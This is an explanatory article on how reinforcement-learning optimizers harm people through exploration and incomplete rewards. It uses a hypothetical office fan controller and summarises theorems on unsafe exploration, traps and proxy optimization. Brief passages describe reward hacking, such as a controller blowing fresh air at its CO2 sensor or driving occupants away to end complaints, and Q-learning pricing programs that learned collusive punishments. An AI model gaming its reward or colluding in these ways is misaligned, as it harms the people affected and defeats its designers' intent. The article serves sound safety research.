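# Harm from trial and error by optimizers that do not model people

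## What it means for an optimizer not to model people

An optimizer is a system that searches for actions that score well on a given measure. Many optimizers search by trial and error. They take an action, receive a score, and take that action more often if the score was high. Engineers have used this method on cooling plants, heat pumps and robots, and the field that studies it is called reinforcement learning. Trial and error can hurt people even when nothing inside the optimizer represents a person. A harmful action may score as well as a harmless one, or the system may have to take an action once before it has any information about its effects.

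### A machine that tries fan settings

An office floor can be ventilated by a supply fan that pushes air in, a return fan that draws it out, and dampers that set how much of the supplied air comes from outdoors. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at a Canadian college, where one unit serves six classrooms and an office area. Suppose the owner of an office floor ventilated this way installs a controller to cut the electricity bill. At fixed intervals, the controller reads a clock, an outdoor thermometer and the electricity meter, then sets the fan speed.

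The controller's reward, the number its designers built it to raise, is the electricity it saves. Its policy is the rule that turns readings into a fan speed, and it learns by adjusting that rule to raise the total reward over time. (Later rewards usually count slightly less toward the total, because each is multiplied by a factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a reward fifteen steps away counts for 86% of its value.) The people who sit on this floor all day are the affected parties, meaning anyone whom an action can hurt, whether or not the controller has any reading of them.

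A controller that only repeated its best setting so far would never find a better one, so it also has to explore, which means taking some actions partly to find out what they do. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simple method called ε-greedy, in which the controller picks the best-scoring action most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that such rules do nothing to avoid dangerous actions. An exploratory action taken without predicting its effect on people is a blind trial, such as switching the fans off at two in the afternoon to see how the meter reading changes.

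The effects of most bad fan settings are reversible, since someone opens a window or the next setting clears the air. A trap is a state from which no later action can restore what was lost. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two actions. Action *a* always earns a reward of 1. Action *b* moves the learner permanently to a state where it earns 0. Kosoy measures the loss in reward, which is natural for a theory of learning but here omits injuries that the reward does not measure. If an occupant with severe asthma has an attack in the stale air and suffers lasting injury, they have fallen into a trap, but the injury does not change the electricity meter's reading.

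Real installations are more careful than this imaginary one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments by Luo and colleagues on the cooling of two commercial buildings, with energy savings of 9% and 13%. Exploring in a live building is expensive and unsafe, so the researchers trained their agent on data beforehand, let it explore only occasionally once it was running, and had it hand control back to the existing system whenever it found no safe action. Live tests are also fairly rare, and Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a review in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings included a test in a real building.

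### Learning from outcomes and planning ahead

The fan controller described so far is model-free, meaning that it learns from outcomes alone. One common version, Q-learning, keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each situation *s*, and after every step it corrects the score:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the situation that followed, and α sets how much one experience changes the score. The maximum runs over the actions *a′* available next. If "fans at a quarter speed, Tuesday, 2 p.m." ends up with a high score, the score does not record why. The formula has no terms for air, rooms or lungs, and the optimizer can get a score for an action only by taking it.

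A model-based optimizer uses a world model, either learned or supplied by its engineers, to predict the results of an action. It can compare actions in the model before trying any of them on the building, which greatly reduces trial and error, though someone still has to get the optimizer started. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a model-based learner in an occupied house. The learner saved about 21% of the heat pump's energy, with a very wide margin of error, and the paper lists safe initialization among the method's difficulties.

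A world model need not contain a human model, the part that predicts what people do, want or suffer. For example, *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) simulates a heated house in Brussels with a family of five. The planning controller's world model is made of temperatures (room, walls, floor and so on) linked by resistances to heat flow. The family enters that model as a source of heat, which the equations do not distinguish from a radiator.

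The label "model-free" also needs care, because it describes only what engineers build into an agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, which way the agent would later push each box. These did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. The researchers could also steer the agent's behavior by altering its internal plans. So the agent had learned to predict the long-run effects of its moves, though nobody had built in a predictor. Foresight is much more useful in Sokoban than in a small fan controller, but the result shows that an optimizer may have a world model even if nobody built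 one into it.

Human models can arise in the same way. The essay *Thoughts on Human Models* uses the term for models of human preferences and, more broadly, of human thought and behavior. It argues that even tasks that look independent of people carry some information about them. For example, carbon dioxide (CO2) levels on an office floor rise after nine, dip at lunch and fall in the evening. A learner that comes to predict this pattern has learned something about office workers, whether or not its designers intended this.

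### Observed, predicted, counted

The phrase "does not model humans" runs together three questions about a system.

- **Observed:** do its inputs include any sign of the affected people, such as a motion detector or the CO2 they breathe out?
- **Predicted:** does it work out beforehand what an action will do to them?
- **Counted:** does that effect change its reward?

An optimizer can observe and predict what happens to people without giving it any weight in its objective. Suppose the fan controller gets a CO2 sensor but its reward stays the same. The learner now has a reading that tracks how stale the air is, but it will use that reading only where it helps save electricity.

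The usual reward for a building controller includes an explicit weight on comfort. In the version given by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, the controller loses w_E times the cost of energy plus w_C times the number of degrees by which rooms stray outside a comfort band. In the imaginary fan controller, w_C is zero. In the Brussels simulation it is positive, but the learning controllers cannot observe the family. They receive 27 numbers, including the margins to the comfort limits, the time and the weather forecast. The limits tighten when the family is scheduled to be at home, so if someone stayed in bed with flu on a Wednesday, the inputs would not show it.

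All eight combinations can occur. In the table, a room's temperature or CO2 level stands in for the effect on people, as it does in practice.

| Observed | Predicted | Counted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | The imaginary fan controller: clock, thermometer and meter as inputs, electricity as reward |
| yes | no | no | The same controller with a CO2 reading among its inputs |
| no | yes | no | A planner that computes CO2 from the seating plan, with electricity as its only reward |
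| yes | yes | no | An air-handling controller with a separate CO2 rule, described below |
| no | no | yes | The model-free learners in the Brussels house |
| no | yes | yes | The planner in the Brussels house |
| yes | no | yes | A model-free fan controller with a CO2 sensor and a penalty for stale air |
| yes | yes | yes | A planner with CO2 sensors, a CO2 forecast and a penalty for stale air |

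The air-handling controller comes from *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (2026), where the learner's only goal is to hold a temperature. Ventilation logic outside the learner calculates how much fresh air the rooms need. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that this logic also overrides any action that would push CO2 above 1,000 parts per million. A "no" in the third column therefore means that any protection for the occupants has to come from somewhere other than the reward.

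An optimizer with a "yes" in that column can still cause harm while it learns. If the reward counts stale air but nothing predicts it, the penalty arrives only after the air has gone stale. The model-free controller with the CO2 penalty still has to try the bad setting, probably several times and in several kinds of weather, before that setting's score drops.

In a rough comparison by Liebeskind and colleagues, the weight on comfort shaped the finished controllers more than the presence of a world model did. They ran a planner with a world model and two kinds of model-free learner on the same house, at twelve different weights for discomfort. At the largest weight, the three differed by at most 2% in energy use, while replacing the weighted penalty with a hard requirement to stay within comfort limits changed energy use by 7 to 33%. They also cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward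 structures whose designers had picked the weights by trial and error.

The comparison covers one simulated house with perfect weather forecasts, and the discomfort it measures in kelvin-hours is much less serious than injury. A more important limitation here is that the figures describe controllers after training. Each learner had first taken 1.2 million quarter-hour steps, or about 34 years of heating, which a real family would have had to live through. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the policy a learner ends up with, but it provides no evidence about what happens during training, when a world model that can reject a bad action without trying it should help most.

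### What counts as harm

As the term is used here, an action harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the optimizer not taken it. According to Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, most philosophers consider this definition, called the counterfactual comparative account, the most promising account of harm, but it has a well-known problem. In the standard case, a furious man chokes a philosopher. Had anger management not taught him some restraint, he would have dismembered the philosopher instead. The choking left the victim better off than dismemberment would have, so the plain comparative account absurdly implies that it did no harm.

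Optimizers that explore often produce such cases. Suppose the fan controller cuts the air to a trickle and gives everyone a headache, when its random draw would otherwise have shut the fans off. Immerman's solution is to compare the action with doing nothing at all. That works for the choking case but less well for a fan controller, because the fans always have some setting, and "nothing" could mean off or unchanged since the last step. Amodei and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for a neutral baseline for robots, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive. A sensible baseline for the fan controller is the fan schedule the building used before it had the controller. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) includes such a choice in its formal definition as a "default action".

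Fixing the baseline also answers the objection that failing to benefit someone would count as harming them. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) gives the example of Batman not giving Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, but Batman has not harmed him. Likewise, a controller that supplies as much air as the old schedule did, when it could have supplied more, fails to benefit people but does not harm them. The definition remains in dispute, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a version closer to one that explicitly names the contrasting event. The versions mostly agree on headaches, crashes and crushed hands.

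### Misuse, malfunction and badly written rewards

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort AI risks partly by who, if anyone, intends or knows of the harm. Harm from trial and error by an optimizer that does not model people falls mostly under mistakes, where the system causes harm without realizing it. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid, has no information that a line needs maintenance, and burns the line out. They set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to make severe harm from them unlikely. By severe harm they mean significant harm to humanity, so this judgment has little bearing on a controller that starves one office floor of air all winter. That case also does not fit their definition of a mistake well, because the definition covers only a short sequence of outputs.

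Misuse differs in that a person wants the harm and directs the system to cause it. A landlord who wants some tenants gone and programs the fans to make them ill is misusing the controller. The borderline case is a landlord who only wants a lower bill, suspects that lowering it will give the tenants headaches, and leaves the reward unchanged. The controller still runs its trials without modeling the tenants, but calling the harm an accident of learning would understate the landlord's responsibility, since he suspected it and chose not to change the reward.

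A machine can also fail at a task it has already learned, as when a fan bearing seizes or a sensor sticks, but the resulting harm does not come from trial and error. It is harder to classify the harm from a controller that engineers trained in a simulator and then installed in a building whose air moves differently. If the controller's policy stays fixed, the harm is a malfunction caused by a change in conditions between training and use, a problem that Amodei and colleagues discuss. If it keeps learning on site, its first weeks are a series of trials on the occupants, even though each setting seemed well established in the simulator.

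*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. For example, a controller with a penalty for high CO2 readings might learn to blow fresh air straight at the sensor. Blind trials can happen even when the reward has no such flaw. Amodei and colleagues place unsafe exploration among the failures that can occur under a correct objective, since a learner with a perfect reward still has to find out which actions score badly. Both problems can occur with a controller that loses points for every complaint. Suppose that one afternoon, in a blind trial, it happens to let a meeting room grow unbearably stuffy, and the complaints stop because everyone leaves. If it then does the same every afternoon because the score was good, it is reward hacking, using a flaw in the reward that it found by hurting people.

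## Why trying everything ends in harm

Suppose the fan controller has ten settings. In 90% of hours it runs the setting that has saved the most electricity so far, and in the other 10% it picks one of the ten at random. One setting gives the occupants headaches. Over 1,000 hours the controller picks at random about 100 times, and it picks that setting in about 10 of them.

How long the bad setting runs after the first of those picks depends on the reward. If headaches lower the reward, the bad setting never becomes the controller's top-rated setting, and the occupants put up with it for about 10 hours in all. But the bad setting may also be the cheapest, and headaches may not affect anything the controller measures. In that case, the controller takes 100 hours on average to pick the bad setting at random. If one trial is enough to reveal how cheap it is, the controller then runs it in 91%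 of the remaining hours (the 90% in which it runs its top-rated setting, plus a tenth of the random picks), or about 820 hours.

Two kinds of harm are mixed together in that total. About 10 of the hours are harm from trying, which comes from actions the optimizer takes to find out what they do. The other 810 are harm from keeping what worked, which comes from actions the optimizer repeats because they scored well. Exploring less often has very different effects on the two:

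| Share of random picks | Running time | Harm from trying | Harm from keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 810 hours |
| 1% | 1,000 hours | 1 hour | 364 hours |
| 10% | 10,000 hours | 100 hours | 8,910 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 8,910 hours |

Exploring a tenth as often removes nine tenths of the harm from trying settings, but only postpones the harm from keeping the cheap one. The cautious controller does better over 1,000 hours because it often hasn't found the cheap setting yet, but that advantage is gone by 10,000 hours.

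Headaches are temporary, but suppose a single hour at the bad setting were fatal. Each hour would then carry a 1% chance of a death, so the chance of no deaths in *n* hours would be 0.99ⁿ. The chance of at least one fatal hour would be 63% after 100 hours and over 99.99% after 1,000. A penalty for deaths, like the penalty for stale air, would come too late to change these figures.

### Worlds where every mistake is reversible

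Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define an environment as ergodic if a learner in any state can reach any other state through some sequence of actions, which means that any mistake can eventually be undone. They object that almost all exploration methods rely on this assumption, and that researchers present it as a harmless technicality even though it rarely holds in practice. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot get itself back into the air.

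Theorists have good reason to make the assumption, because they can prove very little without it. They usually judge a learner by its regret, the gap between the reward it collected and what the best policy would have collected. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gives an example much like Kosoy's trap. One action leads permanently to "heaven", where every later step gives a reward of 1, and the other to "hell", where every later step gives 0. If the learner has no information about which is which, it can only guess, so its expected regret after *T* steps is at least *T*/2 whatever algorithm it uses. In an ergodic world, the learner could recover from the same wrong guess within a few steps.

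(The vocabulary is a bit of a mess. Osband and Van Roy call the property defined above "communicating", and they reserve "ergodic" for environments in which every state stays reachable whatever policy the learner follows.)

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory still assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. Some researchers periodically reset the learner to its starting point, which is easy in a simulator but impossible in a building full of people. Others compare the learner only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up, so a learner stuck in a disastrous state can still score well.

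*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a weaker assumption called "recoverability". It requires only that a learner who switches to the best policy late can still recover most of the value, and that repairing a mistake sacrifices less value as time goes on. This assumption is weaker because it concerns only the best policy, but a fatal trap violates it too.

In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use the word in a third way, for rewards whose average over many learners equals the average over one learner's long life. Their example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The detour takes 20 steps and is safe. For a single trip, the direct route has the higher expected score, about 89 points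 against 80. But as with the fatal fan setting, a 1% risk per trip gives a 63% chance of destruction within 100 trips. After about two dozen trips, the detour has the higher expected total.

All of these definitions concern the states and rewards in the learner's own problem, so they can miss permanent harm to people the problem leaves out. The fan controller's problem consists of a clock, an outdoor temperature and a meter reading. Those readings can take any of their usual values again next week, even if somebody died this afternoon. A researcher could therefore find the problem ergodic and apply every guarantee that follows, even though a mistake by the controller can kill people in the building.

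Even where ergodicity holds, it guarantees only that the learner can leave a bad state. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that in an ergodic environment, a policy that gives every action some probability will visit every state in the limit. A learner following such a policy will therefore visit any states in which people are hurt.

### The theorem about curiosity

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter worked out what happens to a learner that explores thoroughly in a dangerous world. Their result applies to agents that meet a standard called asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) for learners that start out knowing almost nothing about their environment.

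Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value V of a policy is its expected future reward, discounted for delay and rescaled so that it also lies between 0 and 1. Write V* for the value of the best possible policy from the agent's present position, and V^π for the value of the policy the agent actually follows. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

V* − V^π → 0 as time goes on, with probability 1,

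in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to close the gap on average. It may go on making bad mistakes forever, as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time.

This is a lower bar than it sounds, because V* starts from wherever the agent is now. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that has walked into an inescapable hell counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself on its first step and earns nothing afterwards. It passes. (The paper's own agent is more sensible. It explores more when it expects to learn more, and it was the first agent that anyone proved strongly optimal in this setting.)

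The 2020 theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven. Under this assumption, the agent's value never approaches 1, so there is always some room for improvement. The fan controller satisfies this if a reward of 1 means using no electricity, since its savings will always fall well short of that.

The main step in the proof is a "Try Everything" lemma. It states that if a situation keeps coming up and a computer could recognize it, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out from it, infinitely many times, every finite plan that a computer could follow.

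Suppose the plan is "fans off at 2 p.m. on a weekday" and the controller tries it five times and never again. Suppose also that a second building behaves exactly like the real one until someone turns the fans off at 2 p.m. for the sixth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This building is unrealistic, but a short program could simulate it, so it belongs to the class in which the controller has to do well. Since the controller never makes a sixth attempt, it has the same experiences in both buildings and so behaves the same way in both.

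In the imaginary building, one more attempt would bring the value to 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the controller's value stays below 1, so a gap remains every weekday at 2 p.m., forever. The controller is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the imaginary building, which contradicts the premise. The same argument works for a sixth or thousandth attempt. The proof extends it to plans of several steps by adding one step at a time. If the agent carries out the first *m* − 1 steps infinitely often, it is repeatedly one action away from a possible heaven, and it must sometimes take that action.

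One of the authors gives a more familiar version from his childhood, when he wondered whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He didn't think so and never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

An event is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of *k* steps would cause the event with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan again and again. After *N* separate attempts, the probability that the event still hasn't happened is at most (1 − ε)^N, which shrinks to zero as *N* grows. If ε is one in a thousand, the probability that the event has happened is above 99% after 5,000 attempts. So, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, as the theorem states. For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove nearly the same result, limited to situations that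 take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The paper's title comes from the event "the agent gets destroyed". Either this happens, or the agent becomes unable to cause it, which is called incapacitation. An advanced agent acting in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

### Putting a bystander in the agent's place

The proof uses no facts about destruction, and Cohen and colleagues say that the theorem is much more general than the case they emphasize. "A bystander is killed" can therefore replace their "the agent gets destroyed", though this application of the theorem needs some care.

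In the paper, an event is a set of histories of the agent's own actions, observations and rewards. If a camera or a fire alarm feeds into the controller, a death will usually show up in its history, and the theorem applies directly. The blind fan controller has no such input. Its meter readings can be identical whether or not a person died, so for this controller "a bystander is killed" is not an event in the paper's sense.

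The lemma still applies, though, because "fans off at 2 p.m. on a weekday" refers only to an action and a clock. An asymptotically optimal controller would turn the fans off at that time again and again, without end. If people keep working on the floor and each such afternoon has at least some fixed chance of killing one of them, a death eventually follows by the same arithmetic as before. This extra premise is about the building and its occupants, which the controller need not observe.

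The second half of the theorem also has different implications for a bystander. An agent that loses all access to its own destruction is seriously disabled, but harm to a bystander may become inaccessible simply because an engineer has fitted a minimum airflow that the controller cannot override, because everyone has moved out, or because the controller burned out its own fan motor before it killed anyone. The theorem doesn't specify the order of events, so it doesn't rule out this last outcome.

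More surprisingly, the result holds even if the agent models people. An asymptotically optimal agent might correctly predict that its next action will kill somebody, but it would still have to take that action sooner or later, because it has to do well even in the absurd world where one more attempt brings maximum reward forever. The harm comes from requiring the agent to succeed in every possible world, which prevents it from permanently ruling out any action. The theorem therefore does not show that ignorance of people causes the harm.

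This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a learner to be both safe and certain to find the best policy by itself. Cohen and colleagues give up that certainty and leave exploration to a mentor, a person or trusted system that chooses actions in the learner's place.

### Real learners and finite lifetimes

No machine satisfies the theorem's premise. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no program with a deterministic policy can be even weakly asymptotically optimal across all computable environments. For any such program, they construct a world that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the program is about to choose. The program never receives any reward, while a policy that always chose a different action would receive the maximum. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that, for strong optimality, a simple change extends the result to programs that choose at random.

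Taken literally, the theorem describes ideal agents that nobody can build, but it is still relevant because practical methods often get their guarantees in a similar way. Plaut and colleagues write that most learning algorithms with formal regret guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviors. Recent theory of ideal agents does the same. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes repairing a gap in an earlier optimality proof by adding ε-greedy exploration, the rule the fan controller uses. This addition makes it possible to prove that the agent eventually performs within a small margin of the best.

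A more practical objection is that the theorem concerns infinite time, while buildings last for decades. How much a shorter time reduces the risk depends on how quickly exploration falls off. Suppose the controller explores with probability 1/*t* in hour *t*, so that it explores less and less but never stops for good. The chance that it has tried the fatal setting is 53% after 1,000 hours and only 76% after a century. If exploration falls off faster, as 1/*t*², the chance never rises above about 16%, however long the building stands. But the controller then has about an 84% chance of never trying any particular good setting. A building owner still faces the theorem's dilemma, but might reasonably accept those odds.

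Finite time protects even better against harms that require a long series of wrong actions. Suppose one hour without air is harmless but eight in a row are fatal. If the controller only picked at random, it would take over a trillion years, on average, to keep the fans off for eight consecutive hours.

The controller doesn't have to reach a full day with the fans off by random picks alone. It can learn from one hour with the fans off how much electricity that saves. If the reward omits air quality, the controller comes to choose "off" in 91% of hours, and the fans then stay off all day on about 47% of eight-hour working days. By trying settings and keeping those that score well, it reaches in weeks a harm that random trying would almost certainly never reach. The low odds of reaching a harm at random protect people only where the steps toward it don't increase the reward.

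### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

A learner might also decide that it has explored enough. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the different ways its environment might work. It updates these probabilities as evidence comes in and always follows the policy with the highest expected reward under them. It therefore explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward than exploring loses.

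The best-known ideal agent of this kind is AIXI, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence, though no computer can run it. Once AIXI is certain enough about its environment, it stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter report Orseau's proof that AIXI is therefore not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem about curiosity does not apply to it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, explains that the agent eventually decides its current policy is good enough and the expected payoff doesn't justify more exploration.

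Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives no reward until some unknown step *i*, and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and 1/(2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)) to each starting step *i*, so the probability that action 1 gives a reward from the beginning is 1/4.

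If the agent never explores, its value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries action 1 once, on the first step. With probability 1/4 it discovers a reward of 1 and keeps it forever. With probability 3/4 it gets nothing for one step and then goes back to 0.5. The value of this plan is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which beats 0.5, so the agent should explore early on.

Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The probability that action 1 never pays has gone up to 102/103, and a later start has only 1/103 left. Even if we generously assume that another trial would succeed at once in all of the remaining cases, its value is at most

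(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

That is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. By the same arithmetic, a failed trial as early as step 9 would permanently end exploration.

Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable behavior, given what happens to agents that keep going. An agent that stops might miss something good, but it also stops making blind trials. As a safety measure, however, stopping depends entirely on the prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic" prior for AIXI that gives a high probability to a world where any departure from some chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, it sees no evidence against this belief, so the belief never weakens. The agent departs from the policy only if the reward it expects from following it has fallen close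 to zero.

The chosen policy can be any policy that a computer could run. The dogmatic agent will stick to it whether it is the building's old fan schedule, which does the occupants no harm, or the cheap setting that causes headaches. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, similarly conclude that AIXI may avoid traps or be steered into them, depending on its prior.

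The Bayesian agent also counts only lost reward against a trial. In the example, a failed trial lowers its value by 0.05. If a trial also injured a bystander and the reward left the injury out, the loss would still be 0.05, and the agent would explore exactly as much as before. Ending exploration also doesn't remove the harm from keeping what worked. A fan controller that stops exploring after settling on the cheap setting will run that setting every hour, while the controller that kept making random picks ran it in 91% of hours.

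## When harm to people leaves the reward unchanged

An optimizer that keeps what works will keep running a cheap fan setting that causes headaches, because the headaches don't lower its reward. It may even push a quantity missing from its reward to an extreme when that quantity uses up something that could raise the reward instead.

### Ten units to divide

Suppose a workshop has ten units of electricity to divide between its machines and its ventilation. The machines get *x* units, which determine the output, and the ventilation gets *y* units, which determine the air quality. Both have diminishing returns, and the true value of a division, counting both the workers' health and the owner's income, is √x + √y. An optimizer controls the division, and its reward is *x*.

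| Output *x* (the reward) | Air quality *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The first unit that the optimizer moves to the machines is a small improvement, so an owner who checked at that point would be pleased. From (5, 5) onward, every move does damage, and the last does more damage than the previous four combined. The reward does not reflect the damage, because it rises by exactly 1 with each move. As long as the ventilation has any electricity left, the optimizer can increase its reward by moving more to the machines.

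### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person's true utility *U* rises with each of *L* attributes of the world. A state *s* of the world is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. *C* also rises with every attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the optimizer a proxy reward that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others, and the optimizer increases this reward as far as it can.

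Their first theorem states that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the room this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher reward, so the process would not have settled.

The proof doesn't use *U*, so it also covers people whose welfare the owner doesn't value, as long as protecting them takes resources away from the reward.

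Reaching the floor isn't always bad for the person who set the reward. If output mattered five times as much, the true value would be 5√x + √y, and shutting off the air completely would raise it from 12.4 to 15.8. (The workers would still have no air.) The second theorem gives the conditions under which the person must lose. Choose any level of utility *u*, however low. Whatever incomplete proxy the person picked, optimizing it eventually brings true utility down to *u* or below if two conditions hold:

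- For every *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, so that things can get that bad before it stops falling.

The compactness condition is also necessary. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that an optimizer pursues to the limit while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. In the workshop, air quality cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16.

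Diminishing returns are the usual reason for compactness. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of room it takes up, or (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). Compactness follows if every sensitivity falls toward zero as its attribute grows and some technical conditions hold. In the workshop, the sensitivities are 1/(2√x) for output and 1/(2√y) for air. At (4, 6) they are 0.25 and 0.20, so moving electricity to the machines helps. At (9, 1) they are 0.17 and 0.50.

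This suggests rewarding the attributes with the highest sensitivity and changing the reward before further optimization does more harm than good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the optimizer wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Holding the omitted attributes constant also works in their model, and penalties for side effects are meant to approximate this. But updating the reward requires someone to measure the air, and people often leave out what they can't easily measure.

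The paper's example is a system that ranks posts for users. The designers care about the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the reward counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, equally weighted, the optimum has about 7.1 of each and no content diversity or community well-being, for a total of 14.1.

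The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that everything competes with everything else. If bad air slows the machinists down, removing the last of the ventilation lowers output, so an optimizer rewarded for output will leave them some air. But it will leave only enough that adding more would not raise output, and lung damage that takes twenty years to appear may not affect output at all.

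Every extra euro a seller charges costs the buyer a euro, but a seller who charges too much loses the sale, because the buyer either goes without or buys from a competitor. These two pressures protect buyers even from a seller who cares only about profit. The pricing experiments test whether a learner can escape the pressure from competitors by trial and error.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

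The clearest controlled experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated firms sell similar products, and each lets a separate Q-learning program set its price. In every period, both programs choose from the same 15 prices at the same time. The buyers are a formula. The share of them who choose firm 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1 ],

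where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, μ = 1/4 sets how easily buyers switch, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. Each unit costs the firm 1 to make. The programs know none of this. Each one observes the two prices from the previous period and its own profit, so buyers affect it only through the money it earns.

In this market the competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, is 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes the firms' joint profit, is 1.93. Both figures come from *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of the experiment.

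Each program has 3,375 scores to learn, one for each of the 15 prices it can choose after each of the 225 possible pairs of last-period prices. It starts by choosing at random and does so less often over time, with probability e^(−βt) in period *t*. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. With both rates in the middle of the range tested, this took 850,000 periods on average.

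On a scale where 0 is the competitive level of profit and 1 is the monopoly level, the programs' average profit was between 0.7 and 0.9 for every combination tested. In the setting studied most closely, when both programs settled on the same price, that price was most often 1.78. By the standard formula for consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, buyers have 38% less surplus at this price than at the competitive price. The share who buy nothing rises from 6% to 17%. Buyers lose about 0.27 per head and the firms gain about 0.20, so some of the loss benefits nobody.

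To find out why the prices stayed up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. This price war made the original cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time. Economists call such a response a punishment and reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that punishments sustain. Nobody had programmed these punishments, and the programs had no way to communicate except through their prices.

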